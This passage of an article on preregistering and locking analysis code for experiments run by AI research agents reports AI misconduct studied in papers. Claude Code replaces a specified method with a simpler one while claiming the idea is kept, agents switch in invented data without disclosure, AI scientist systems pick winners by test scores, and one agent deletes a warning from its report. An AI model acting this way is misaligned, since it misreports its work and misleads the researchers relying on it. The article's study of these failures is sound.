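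Some configurations cross the threshold without any tuning, so the survival rates should be compared with that baseline. In the paper's full results for the food diaries, 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration reached 53%. Hacks survived at about the same rate, so choosing a configuration because it succeeded on the old model gave almost no advantage on the new one. For the peer reviews, only 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold, while 26% of hacks survived, so the hacks seem to have kept some of their advantage.

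The thresholds were also lenient. With 100 diaries, a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two combinations reached that, and neither did so again on the next model. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, but it means most of the diary "hacks" would not have produced a significant result in a paper.

A dishonest researcher could try to choose a configuration especially likely to survive. Thomas and colleagues simulated this by picking either the most extreme configuration on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. When they considered one company's models at a time, it blocked at least half, though some of those samples were very small.

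The protocol didn't noticeably reduce the chance of finding real effects. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. Measuring with the next model detected the effect about as often as measuring again with the same model. The wait for the next eligible model is also short, with a median of 10 days from a random registration date in their study period.

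An experiment that waits for a newer model still needs the registration. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to search would find it. After the release, the agent also needs a runner and a log, since it can query the new model any number of times. An agent inside an AI company may be able to use a model weeks before the public can, so its registration should come before its own first access.

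The method suits experiments in which a language model labels data or grades answers and it doesn't matter which model does so, but not studies of one particular model's behaviour. The evidence so far comes from two tasks with two possible answers each, so it may not carry over to free text or numerical ratings. An agent comparing A and B could have the next eligible model grade the answers, but it would still need new seeds for the training runs.

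An agent could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. The registry AsPredicted makes this harder by blocking near-duplicates, and the OSF does so by making every registration public once its embargo ends.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use these checks to judge whether the registered program, and no other, produced the result:

1. **Files:** Download the registered files, compute their hashes and compare them with those in the runner's log. Check that the manifest includes the data loader, prompts, settings, scorer and container, and that the program doesn't download anything unregistered when it runs.
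2. **Date:** Find the date that the registry or archive generated. It should be earlier than the first run on the real data.
3. **Access:** Find out who controlled the data, the runner and the log. If the agent controlled all of them, matching hashes show only that the registered program *can* produce the result.
4. **Earlier looks:** Check the access records for anyone who read the real results before the registration date, including through another program.
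5. **Runs:** Count the completed runs in the log and compare the total with the computing bill. Ask for an explanation of every repeat, early stop and deleted output.
6. **Seeds and models:** Recompute the seeds from the public event. If the plan called for the next eligible model, check that no other eligible model came out first.
7. **Output:** Run the registered program on the stored raw data in the registered container, and compare every number with the published one.

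## Changing a locked program after it meets real data

The runner starts only the registered program, but that program often doesn't work on the real data. Peikert and colleagues had to add ten lines of recoding to their personality example after opening the data, and they expect most registered programs to need some changes at that stage.

Programs can fail even when the people who wrote them had the data all along. *Analysis of Open Data and Computational Reproducibility in Registered Reports in Psychology* (Obels, Lakens and colleagues, 2020) is the check of 62 Registered Reports that Peikert and colleagues cite. The team could reproduce the main results of 21 articles. Another 15 articles shared both data and code but failed the check. Eight of these were missing part of the code, six had code that produced errors, and one had code so complex that 40 minutes of work covered only a small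 part of the results.

These scripts were published, not preregistered, so the figures do not measure how often preregistered code breaks. However, many scripts for the statistics package SPSS used variables that the data file lacked or labelled differently. Obels and colleagues suspect that the researchers had changed the data or the script during publication. Readers had no record of any such changes or the reasons for them.

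The team also made small repairs, such as correcting folder names. Its members differed in how much they were willing to adjust a script, which is one reason pairs of coders at first agreed only 60% of the time on whether an SPSS script ran. The boundary between repairing a program and changing the analysis is not obvious.

### What a reader can see in the changed lines

Version-control software can list every line that differs between two versions of a program. This list is called a diff. Suppose the agent comparing training methods A and B changes the rule for failed runs:

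```
- if run crashed: return MISSING
+ if run crashed or run diverged: return MISSING
```

The line with a minus sign is the old one. In the earlier example where one of A's runs diverged, this change turns A's 2.6-point deficit into a 2-point lead.

If the plan is written in prose, a reader might miss a change. For example, the plan might refer to "failed runs" and the article to "runs that did not train successfully". Peikert and colleagues point out that a reader who compares two such texts can't tell whether the researchers did something different or only described it differently.

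The length of a diff is a poor guide to its importance. A three-word edit that excludes diverged runs can change the result, while renaming a variable can change fifty lines without affecting it. Diffs are also useful only for text files. If the agent replaces the container or a model's weights, a reader sees a new hash but not what changed.

### What the diff leaves out

The diff does not show whether the agent made the change because of the result. An agent that excludes diverged runs before seeing any scores produces the same diff as one that excludes them after seeing A lose. The agent can attach an explanation, but that is only its own account. The access log is better evidence because it shows whether the agent could have known the result when it made the change.

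Even a correct bug fix can introduce bias. Suppose an agent checks its code for bugs only after an unwelcome verdict. Every bug it finds may be real and every fix correct, but it never looks for bugs that produced a welcome verdict. If A and B are equally good, and the program has a 2.5% chance of returning "supported" both before and after a fix, the agent has up to a 5% chance of getting that verdict from at least one version. The agent can avoid this bias by finishing its search for bugs before anyone sees the verdict, or by searching just as hard after a welcome one.

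Optional changes also multiply the number of possible analyses, as open choices do. An agent that can accept or reject each of ten amendments after seeing the results has 1,024 programs to choose from.

### Classifying and reporting a change

An agent should start by classifying the change, because a misspelled column name and a new hypothesis need different treatment. For the first two kinds in the table, the agent can often prove the classification on simulated data, without using the real results.

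| Kind of change | Example | How to check | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The files call a seed "seed_04" instead of "4" | Both versions give identical output on the same simulated data, apart from the file names | The new result, as confirmatory |
| Defect | The program subtracts A from B | A test on simulated data fails with the old version and passes with the new one | Both results, with the corrected one as the main result |
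| Broken assumption | One extreme score makes the t-interval unreliable | Inspect the data with the labels "A" and "B" hidden | Both results, with the main one chosen before anyone sees either |
| New idea | The agent wants to compare A and B on long questions only | The registered program works as intended | The registered result, plus the new one as exploratory |

Some changes look like formatting but require a decision about the analysis. For instance, if a gender column has a third code, anyone recoding it to compare men and women has to decide what to do with the participants who have that code. The agent should treat such a change as a broken assumption, because the author expected only two codes.

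In their guide *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) suggest that a change is justified if the analysis cannot be carried out without it or if it unequivocally improves the research. Otherwise, they generally advise researchers to keep the registered analysis and add the alternative as a supplement. They advise against arbitrary changes that could favour a result, such as switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test.

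The next step is to decide on the change, if possible without seeing the outcome. When the program stops with an error, the runner can show the error message and the column names but no scores. If the decision depends on the data, the agent can work on a copy with swapped labels. Willroth and Atherton also mention asking an independent statistician to review the planned analysis.

The agent then logs the change. Willroth and Atherton's template has fields for the type of deviation, the reason, the timing, the original wording, a description and the likely effect on readers' conclusions. It distinguishes five possible times for a deviation, from before data collection to after the results are known. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* offers a similar form that researchers can export and deposit in an archive. For a code commitment, the entry should also link to the exact version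 that made the change, as Peikert and colleagues recommend.

The template has a separate section for unregistered steps, which are decisions that the plan didn't cover. In one of Willroth and Atherton's projects, the plan sorted counties into three levels of rurality but didn't specify whether the model should treat them as numbers or as categories, a choice that a registered program would have fixed in advance. One of the researchers ran the models with numbers before realising that the team had meant categories. The team reported both versions, which gave the same pattern of significant results.

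The OSF lets researchers add a dated update to a registration. Willroth and Atherton consider this suitable for correcting an omission before data collection or analysis begins, but not once the results are known. After that, the change belongs in the article, where readers will see it. Disclosing a deviation seems to do little harm to editors' opinion of a paper. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how deviations would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). Deviations that researchers disclosed averaged 3.3, and those discovered during peer review averaged 1.3. Only a fifth of the editors they contacted are in the sample, and those who replied may care more about the subject than most.

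Finally, the agent runs both versions and reports both results. If the results agree, the reader has little reason to worry about the change. If they disagree, the conclusion depends on the change, and the article should state that prominently.

### When a change affects the claim

Whether a result remains confirmatory depends on the claim as well as the code. Peikert and colleagues imagine an experiment on whether a task's novelty affects reaction times. The registered analysis adjusts for two covariates, working memory and fluid intelligence, but in the real data these are so strongly correlated that the model can't separate their effects. The researchers therefore combine them into a single component and adjust for that.

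The change contradicts the assumption that working memory and fluid intelligence are distinct, but it leaves the experiment's main claim intact because that claim is about novelty. If another researcher were using the same data to study the structure of intelligence, the same code change would introduce a new claim, that the two abilities are one, and the result would be exploratory.

The researchers studying novelty may not need the change. A strong correlation between two covariates makes the coefficients of those covariates unreliable, but it has little effect on the estimate for novelty if novelty is unrelated to both. Novelty should be unrelated to them when the researchers assign tasks at random. They can run the analysis with and without the change and expect nearly the same answer. A large difference would suggest another problem.

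Lakens (2024), in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration*, lists finding that such a background assumption is false as one reason to deviate. He judges a deviation by how it affects the test's severity and the inference's validity. A test is severe if it would probably have counted against the claim had the claim been false.

The two criteria can conflict. Correcting a reversed subtraction makes the inference valid, and it doesn't make the test less severe if the agent decides on the correction blind. Excluding diverged runs after A has lost makes the test much less severe, because the agent might have found some other exclusion if this one hadn't helped. But if a real hardware fault made those runs diverge, keeping them could make the inference invalid. In that case the agent should report both versions and label the new one exploratory.

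If new data are easy to generate, the agent can also register the amended program and run it on new seeds. The new result can then be confirmatory, though the old one remains exploratory.

### Agents that simplify the experiment

Agents also change programs to get them to finish. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had language models try to take four machine learning ideas from proposal to paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and in all three the researchers identified implementation drift, where an agent that runs into difficulty replaces the specified method with a simpler, more familiar one.

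One experiment was supposed to test a planner that searches a tree of possible futures in a world where actions have random outcomes. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and the job kept hitting time limits. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error and rewrote the training script around a standard method without the tree search. It claimed that the new script preserved the project's core idea, although the tree search had been a central part of that idea.

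In another experiment, the agents were testing a new training signal for a model that learns to predict its environment. The agent writing the code added a single call that stopped the signal from reaching the part of the model it was meant to train. That call would be a small part of a diff, but it removed the innovation the experiment was supposed to test.

The plans in these experiments were prose files, and no lock prevented the agents from editing the code. If the registered manifest had covered the training script, the runner would have rejected the rewritten version. The agent would then have had to request an amendment to replace the method under test, which would have made it a different experiment.

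The fourth attempt led to a published paper after the agents changed their hypotheses. They had predicted that semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, would detect jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). When the method failed its first test, an agent replaced the five original hypotheses with seven about why it fails. This was reasonable, and the paper's abstract reports both the original idea and its failure. But one new hypothesis was that the method would do worse than simple alternatives on the same benchmark where it had just done poorly. Unless the agents tested this on new prompts, the result was exploratory.

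Trehan and Chopra had only four cases and identified the problems by observation, so they can't estimate how common drift is. They used models from 2025, and current agents can probably handle harder implementations before getting stuck. But any agent can run out of time or memory, and simplifying the experiment may still be the easiest response.

### Who approves an amendment

An agent that is trying to finish its experiment should not approve its own changes to the locked program. Approval can instead come from rules fixed in advance, a second agent or a human.

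Fixed rules are the safest option where they apply. They can be if-else branches in the program or a lab's standard procedures, such as one for handling duplicate records. Nobody needs to approve anything after the data arrive, so the results can't influence the decision. But rules only cover problems the author foresaw.

A second agent can handle unexpected problems and read a long diff in seconds. Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agent noticed that the tree search had been removed and objected that the method's name was now misleading. But it called the rewrite "a pragmatic and technically sound choice" and asked only that the change be documented. It was reviewing a finished experiment, so the case doesn't show whether it would have blocked the change beforehand.

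In the jailbreak experiment, nobody flagged degenerate outputs until a human intervened. Trehan and Chopra attribute the agents' overoptimistic evaluations to their reliance on other agents' summary reports. A second agent should therefore see the registered plan, the diff and the raw error logs, but not the first agent's summary. Preferably, it should also be a different model.

A human is slower, and may not understand the code well enough to notice that one call disables the method. Humans can also want a particular result as much as any agent does. However, someone who knows the purpose of the experiment is in a better position to judge whether a change affects the claim, and can take responsibility for the decision. Trehan and Chopra did not compare different approvers, so the best division of work is a matter of judgement. A sensible one would be:

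- **Format changes:** The runner accepts them automatically if both versions give the same output on simulated data.
- **Defects:** A second agent approves the fix if a test fails before it and passes after it.
- **Everything else:** A human who hasn't seen the results decides, with the second agent's comments.

The runner should enforce these decisions by starting only a version whose hash the approver has signed.

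### A run that never finished

Suppose the agent comparing A and B has finished its training runs, except for A's run on seed 4, which crashed. The registered program needs no amendment, even if the agent would prefer to rerun the seed, because it already handles the crash by dropping seed 4 for both methods and continuing with the other nine pairs.

Now suppose the run reached the computing cluster's six-hour limit instead of crashing. The loader recognises only the statuses "finished" and "crashed", so it stops at "timed out" before computing any estimate. There are at least three ways to continue: treat the run as a crash, rerun it, or score its last saved checkpoint.

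Adding a status to a list looks like a format change, but it determines which runs count, so a human has to decide. The approver sees the error message and the system's records, with the methods labelled X and Y, but no scores. The other 19 runs took about four hours each. According to the records, a faulty processor had slowed the machine that ran seed 4. The author's prose plan excludes crashed runs because hardware faults are unrelated to the method, and the same reason applies here. The approver therefore signs this change:

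```
- if run crashed: return MISSING
+ if run crashed or run timed out: return MISSING
```

The log entry would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Unregistered step that affects exclusions |
| Reason | The program had no rule for runs that reached the time limit |
| Timing | After data collection, before anyone saw a score |
| Original code | `if run crashed: return MISSING` |
| Change | Treat a timed-out run as a crash |
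| Effect on readers' conclusions | Removes one pair of ten; results of the other two options reported alongside |

The old version can't produce a result, so the agent reports all three options. Suppose A's lead on the nine remaining seeds is 3, 1, 4, 0, 2, 3, −1, 2 and 4 points. On seed 4, suppose A trails by 4 points when the agent reruns it on a working machine, and by 9 points with the unfinished checkpoint.

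| Treatment of seed 4 | Average lead | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair (approved) | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Supported |
| Rerun A | 1.4 | −0.4 to 3.2 | Inconclusive |
| Score the unfinished run | 0.9 | −1.8 to 3.6 | Inconclusive |

The confirmatory verdict is "supported", because the approver chose the rule without seeing the scores and the fault had nothing to do with A. The article should also state that the support disappears when the missing run is restored. The comparison that uses the unfinished checkpoint deserves less weight, because it sets a partly trained model against a fully trained one. Rerunning the seed would probably have been a better rule to register, because it keeps all ten pairs. The author can use that rule in the next experiment.

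The decision would be different if all of A's runs had taken almost six hours. A itself would then probably have caused the timeout, and dropping the pair could hide a weakness of the method. The agent should then report the timeout as a result and register a new comparison with ten new seeds and a longer limit for both methods.

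## Errors in the experiment that a locked analysis inherits

The timeout on seed 4 stopped the program, so nobody could overlook it. Other faults change the program's input without stopping it. They arise in the instrument, which is everything that produces data for the analysis: prompts, model calls, limits, parsers, scorers and test environments. If the instrument loses some of method A's answers, a locked program will calculate A's score from the rest, and every hash will still match.

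*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which a fault of this kind produced an overwhelming but almost entirely false result.

### An experiment on software tests

Language models often write the tests for their own code, and those tests can run every line of a program without checking much. Mutation testing measures how many faults a set of tests would catch. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate defect, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests "kill" a defect if at least one of them fails on that copy; otherwise the defect "survives".

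Otterson used two models in turn. The Tester, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote a set of tests. The Critic then received a list of the defects that no test had caught and wrote more tests to catch them. It stopped after four rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row caught nothing new. A defect counted as caught if a test failed on the defective copy, so no model judged the outcome.

The experiment had three arms, the conditions it compared, and ran each of them once on five Python programs:

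- the Tester alone
- the Tester followed by a Critic using the same Claude model
- the Tester followed by a Critic using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra

The first hypothesis was that the Claude Critic would kill more defects than the Tester alone. The second was that, among the defects the Tester had missed, the OpenAI Critic would kill more than the Claude Critic.

Otterson fixed the statistic before any paid run. The exact McNemar test looks only at defects that one arm killed and the other missed. If the arms are equally good, each such defect is like a coin toss. If all n of them favour the same arm, the two-sided p-value is

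p = 2 × (1/2)^n

A hypothesis counted as supported only if p was below 0.05 across all the programs together and the difference went in the predicted direction. The runner would not start unless the protocol file exactly matched the committed version. Otterson also promised in advance to report a null result as prominently as a positive one.

The analysis strongly supported the second hypothesis. The OpenAI Critic killed 217 defects that the Claude Critic missed, and the Claude Critic killed none that the OpenAI Critic missed. With n = 217, the formula gives p = 9.5 × 10^-66.

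### The output limit behind the result

Calls to the Claude model were limited to 16,000 output tokens, and calls to the OpenAI model had no such limit. Claude wrote much longer replies. When a reply reached the limit, the test file ended partway, so the system rejected it and credited the Critic with zero kills. The rejection notes did not mention length.

Otterson raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and added a check that flags any reply that reaches it. Four of the 15 results were invalid, and Otterson reran those arms where possible. On the program packaging, both of the Claude Critic's rounds had stopped at exactly 16,000 tokens. In the rerun, it caught 32 more defects, for a total of 68 out of 69, the same as the OpenAI Critic.

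The other 185 defects came from the program attrition-risk-ml. Four attempts to rerun the Claude Critic on that program failed for an unrelated technical reason. Before the last attempt, Otterson had committed to recording the result as missing if it failed too, so the comparison excludes that program.

After the repair, the two Critics differed on only five defects. All five were in the same program and favoured OpenAI, so p was 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, and the second hypothesis was not supported. This is weak evidence that the Critics are equally good, because 0.0625 is the lowest p-value that five defects can give. On the other three programs, both Critics killed every defect or all but one, so they could hardly differ there. Packaging was also rerun only once, so chance may explain part of the change.

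The repair strengthened the evidence for the first hypothesis. The Claude Critic now beat the Tester alone by 105 defects to 0, compared with 79 to 5 before, because the limit had been discarding the Critic's work in that comparison too.

The original p-value was so extreme because the test treated the 217 defects as independent. They came from only two programs, and a single truncated reply could lose dozens of them at once. Otterson acknowledges that defects within a program are not independent, and had planned separate results for each program partly for that reason. Those results would have shown readers that the p-value rested on only two programs, though they could not have exposed the limit.

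### How Otterson found the faults

Otterson's automatic checks were better than most. They caught a configuration error that kept the system from collecting new tests, and a crash that would have recorded every defect as a survivor. Otterson also added a dry run that called no models, and a probe with a test that was certain to kill a defect. None of these checks caught the output limit, because it caused no crash and produced only a plausible note about a rejected file.

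The bug was found during a critical review of the finished analysis, which examined why those particular rounds had failed. Otterson had predicted the result, so researchers who look for bugs only when a result is unwelcome would have missed this one.

During the experiment, Otterson logged ten numbered amendments to the protocol and one to a prompt template, each with its reason and cost. Recorded spending on models was $11.05, of which only $4.23 went on results that counted. The number of amendments is less suspicious than it might look, because a reader can check each one and several made the instrument fail visibly where it had previously recorded a wrong number.

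After Otterson had drafted the paper, a language model from a different family reviewed it and found a confound that reviewers from the same family had missed. The Tester had written new initial tests in every arm, and their quality varied widely by luck. Over five attempts on one program, the Tester killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 defects. An arm could therefore do better because it started with better tests, even if its Critic added nothing. The registered analysis could not separate the Critic's effect from that of the initial tests.

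### The second experiment

Otterson removed the confound by giving all three arms the same initial tests. The Tester wrote five sets for each of four programs, and each arm continued from an identical copy, which made 20 comparisons. Otterson published the protocol before writing the runner. It had rules for most of what could go wrong:

- Mechanical checks decide whether to accept a set of initial tests, whatever its number of kills. The Tester gets at most three attempts per comparison and seven per program.
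- Before a Critic starts, the system measures the initial tests again. If the surviving defects have changed, it discards the whole comparison and draws a new set of tests.
- A crashed run gets one rerun. If that fails too, the result is missing.
- Nobody reruns a valid result.

The system applied these rules twice. It replaced one comparison because the test gave inconsistent results, and it reran one run that a timeout had stopped. The single rerun succeeded. Neither event required a decision from anyone who might have preferred a particular outcome.

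On average, the Claude Critic caught 78% of the defects that the initial tests had missed, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%. The OpenAI Critic caught 17.8 percentage points more (3.9 to 34.7) and cost less than a fifth as much. Otterson had registered this second comparison as a pilot without a verdict, because four programs are too few to settle it.

The old fault also recurred, with Claude's replies reaching the new limit three times. In one comparison on packaging, the system rejected one of the Claude Critic's rounds for bad formatting and another for its length. The Claude Critic therefore killed no defects, while the OpenAI Critic killed 39 of the 40 remaining. That comparison accounted for 39 of the OpenAI Critic's 66 extra kills, and excluding it shrinks the gap to 12.9 points.

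Whether to count the truncated replies depends on the question. Someone choosing which system to install should count them, because they would lose that work in practice, but someone asking which model is better at finding defects should leave them out. Otterson registered the first question and describes the result as a difference between two whole set-ups, including their limits and software.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and two of the four programs in the second experiment are Otterson's own. An AI assistant drafted the text from the experimental records. Otterson reports checking every claim against those records, but at least one error remains. A passage on the first experiment describes three of its four comparable programs as Otterson's own, while the paper's table lists two. The kill rates may not generalize to other software. The account of the output limit is more reliable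 because it depends mainly on token counts that Otterson has published.

### When a fault affects one arm more than another

Suppose method A would answer 66% of the test questions correctly and baseline B 64%, but A's answers are longer. An output limit cuts off 10% of A's answers and 1% of B's, and the parser marks every cut-off answer wrong. If those answers would have been right as often as the rest, A's score falls to 59.4% and B's to 63.4%, so A trails by 4 points instead of leading by 2.

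The registered program would then return "contradicted". With ten seeds and the variability assumed earlier, its interval would run from about −5.4 to −2.5. With 100 seeds, the interval would narrow to between −4.4 and −3.6, still excluding the true value and by a wider margin. Simulated run records would not reveal the fault, because they are made without the real model calls.

If the limit cut off 10% of the answers from both methods, A would still lead by 1.8 points. A fault that affects both arms equally usually weakens a comparison, but one that mainly affects one arm can create or reverse a difference.

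Giving both arms the same token limit does not guarantee equal treatment. *LatentMD* (2026), which tested how models format Markdown, limited every model to 7,168 tokens. The limit cut off 12.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies and under 1% of those from the other models. Gemini's rate reached 26% on requests involving the programming language Go, so the limit's effect also depended on the choice of questions.

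A low token limit can greatly reduce a model's scores. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that lowering a small reasoning model's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 cut its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. The lower limit interrupted 93% of its attempts.

However, frequent truncation can be harmless. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) scored the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of the same outputs. On one set of questions, 248 of a model's 348 outputs ran past 40 tokens, but 84 were correct at every limit because the longer outputs were wrong even when the model had room to finish.

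Otterson lists other sources of such bias besides output length: timeouts, rate limits, retry rules, and parsers that accept one model's formatting quirks but not another's.

### Choices that code fixes but does not justify

Locked analysis code can run correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Someone has to choose the benchmark (the set of test questions), the baseline, the data split and the metric before writing any of the code. Committing the code records these choices precisely but does not correct poor ones.

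In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder but points out that it leaves scientists' incentives unchanged. Someone who wants a favourable result can therefore look for one earlier, by registering a test the method is likely to pass.

An experiment can easily favor one method by tuning the baseline badly, and a locked analysis will inherit that error. Suppose method A and baseline B are equally good, but each one's score depends on its settings, with a standard deviation of 1 point across reasonable choices. The best of 20 settings will score about 1.9 points above average. If the agent tunes A over 20 settings and runs B with one typical setting, the locked program will return "supported" about 75% of the time. New seeds will not remove the advantage, because A's settings really are better. The agent should give both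 methods the same number of tuning runs and register the tuning logs.

The data split determines which data the agent uses for training, for choosing between versions (the validation set) and for the final test. A leak between these sets inflates the score. Test questions can also leak into a model's original training data before the experiment begins. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites a project that faithfully recreated a benchmark with new questions and found that accuracy fell by up to 8%. If the leak favours method A's starting model over method B's, the effect will look like an advantage of method A.

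The metric also has to be a good proxy for something people care about. Otterson counted killed defects, but a test that catches small artificial defects may miss the bugs programmers really make. Some altered copies may also behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them. Locking the code that computes the count doesn't make it a better measure of software quality, so a plan should explain in prose why the count is a reasonable substitute for quality.

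### How two AI scientist systems made these choices

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry a project from idea to finished paper. They checked whether the systems chose convenient benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics, or selected results after seeing them.

The task was invented so that the systems could not have memorised it. Each question shows a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

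**Benchmarks.** Luo and colleagues created 20 datasets, from very easy to very hard, gave them meaningless names and shuffled their order for each run. They asked each system to pick four, and showed it the best previous score on each dataset. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of these it picked the first four on the list. A random choice would do so about once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets. It made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it wasn't shown the previous scores.

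**Data leakage.** The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a system that hadn't trained on those labels could score at most about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that it had. They ran each system 20 times and found no such case. Kasirzadeh (2025) said in a talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems did train on the test labels, but the paper's results do not support this. Both systems did sometimes replace the supplied data with a subset or with invented data, and the papers they generated didn't always disclose it. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four runs where it had replaced the data.

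Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid metrics, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They corrupted some test labels so that scores on one metric would be worse. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 consistently reported the more favourable metric. But Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour metric came first. The AI Scientist v2 used neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and reported something else, such as its training loss.

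Both systems run several versions of a project and, once the results are in, use a model to choose the best. Luo and colleagues gave this model five candidates ranked by their training and validation scores. The test scores followed the same ranking in the control condition, and in the other condition the researchers reversed them and changed nothing else. The model should ignore test scores when selecting, so its choices should have been the same in both conditions.

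| System and candidate | Chosen in the control condition | Chosen with test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best in validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in validation | 0% | 49% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. This failure was the clearest of the four, and it is p-hacking in the ordinary sense. The systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ today, but the flaw is in the design because both systems show test scores to the model that selects the winner.

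### Which of the four a code commitment would have stopped

| Pitfall | Effect of a code commitment |
|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | Would not have stopped it. Both systems chose datasets before running any experiments: The AI Scientist v2 in its initial idea and Agent Laboratory just after preparing the data. A lock at that point would have preserved the choice. |
| Data leakage | Would have stopped the switch to other data if the manifest included the dataset's hash. A leak written into the registered program would remain. |
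| Metric misuse | Would have stopped changes of metric after registration. Agent Laboratory chose its metric while planning, so that choice would remain. |
| Selection after the results | Would have stopped it if the agent registered before seeing any test scores, and the program chose a candidate by validation score and only then opened the test data. |

Human researchers also switch to smaller datasets without explanation. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found papers that used only part of a benchmark, usually because running all of it cost too much, without saying so or explaining how they chose that part. Others ran the same benchmark with different software around the model and did not identify that software. A registration should therefore give the number of questions, the rule for choosing them, and the exact version of the software around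 the model.

### Checks on the instrument

Every arm should have the same limits on tokens, time and retries, and those limits should be high enough that few runs reach them. The agent can measure typical lengths in a pilot to help set them. The checks must also cover every arm. Otterson's repaired system detects truncation only in Claude's replies, because only those calls specify a limit. If OpenAI's servers cut off a reply, the system would still reject it without showing why. Otterson found no sign that this had happened.

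If the instrument can't measure something, it should also stop or record a specific status such as "truncated", never a zero that looks like an ordinary wrong answer. The agent can also check that the instrument is able to detect a difference. One researcher's project log, *Amendments to the pre-registration*, describes an audit of 30 sample outputs. The audit found that none of 11 scoring criteria for code was active, so those criteria could not have separated good code from bad. The researcher redesigned them and filed all five of the log's amendments before the main run.

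Even with equal limits and loud failures, one arm may lose more data than another, so the registered program should count the truncated, refused, unreadable and crashed runs in each arm and print the counts beside the verdict. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power, found that two models produced 843 of the 989 truncated replies in Swahili, and excluded both from its language comparisons. It then recalculated one refusal rate without the remaining truncated replies, and the rate fell only from 26.6% to 25.4%.

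To decide when truncation matters, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the share of truncated replies by the difference in pass rate between truncated and complete replies, and flags any result where the product is at least 0.04 in absolute value. The product is the amount by which truncated replies shift the overall pass rate. In the example above, it is 0.10 × 0.66 = 0.066 for method A, which the rule would flag, and about 0.006 for method B. An agent could register the same rule and have the program return "inconclusive" when the shifts in the two arms differ by more than a stated amount.

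Dropping the truncated answers instead can bias the comparison. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so if A loses its longest answers, it may be scored on an easier set of questions than B. It is better to rerun both arms with a higher limit, or at least to compare them only on questions that both finished.

Finally, someone who didn't build the experiment should read it critically, with access to more than the paper. For each of the four pitfalls, Luo and colleagues had a language model check 200 projects, half of which contained the pitfall. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the faults, so natural ones may be harder or easier to find.

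The reader should examine a random sample of raw replies from each arm, including rejected ones, preferably before anyone sees the verdict. A reviewer who had opened Claude's rejected test files would have seen that they broke off mid-program. Even several AI reviewers may all miss the same error. In one audit in *DiscoveryAgent*, all three auditors failed to notice that a research agent had deleted from its report a warning that it had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate its model.

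## From the program's output to the written claim

Suppose the instrument works and the locked program runs once. Method A leads baseline B by 0.8 points on one benchmark, with p = 0.04. With ten seeds, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about 0.05 to 1.55 points. Its lower end is above zero and its upper end is above the registered one-point margin, so the program returns "supported".

The agent still has to write an abstract. It could make a narrow claim, such as "On this benchmark, A scored 0.8 points higher than B on average over ten seeds (95% interval 0.05 to 1.55)," or an inflated one, such as "A significantly improves the reasoning of language models."

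Both claims rest on the same p-value. But the experiment covered only one starting model and one set of questions, which may not measure reasoning very well. "Significantly" is correct in the statistical sense, though many readers will take it to mean "by a lot". The best estimate of the lead is less than one point, which the author considered the smallest lead that matters.

A decision rule specifies how the estimates become a verdict, and someone then has to apply the rule faithfully and report the result in the abstract. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the immigration study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, treats these as separate layers. The distinction is useful because a bad rule needs a different remedy from a good rule that the writer ignores.

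### How human teams drew conclusions from their results

The human teams in the immigration study came from a larger project. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, so nobody needed a particular result.

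Each team concluded that its results supported or rejected the hypothesis, or that the data could not test it. Sixteen teams gave separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions: 54 rejections, 23 in support and 12 "not testable".

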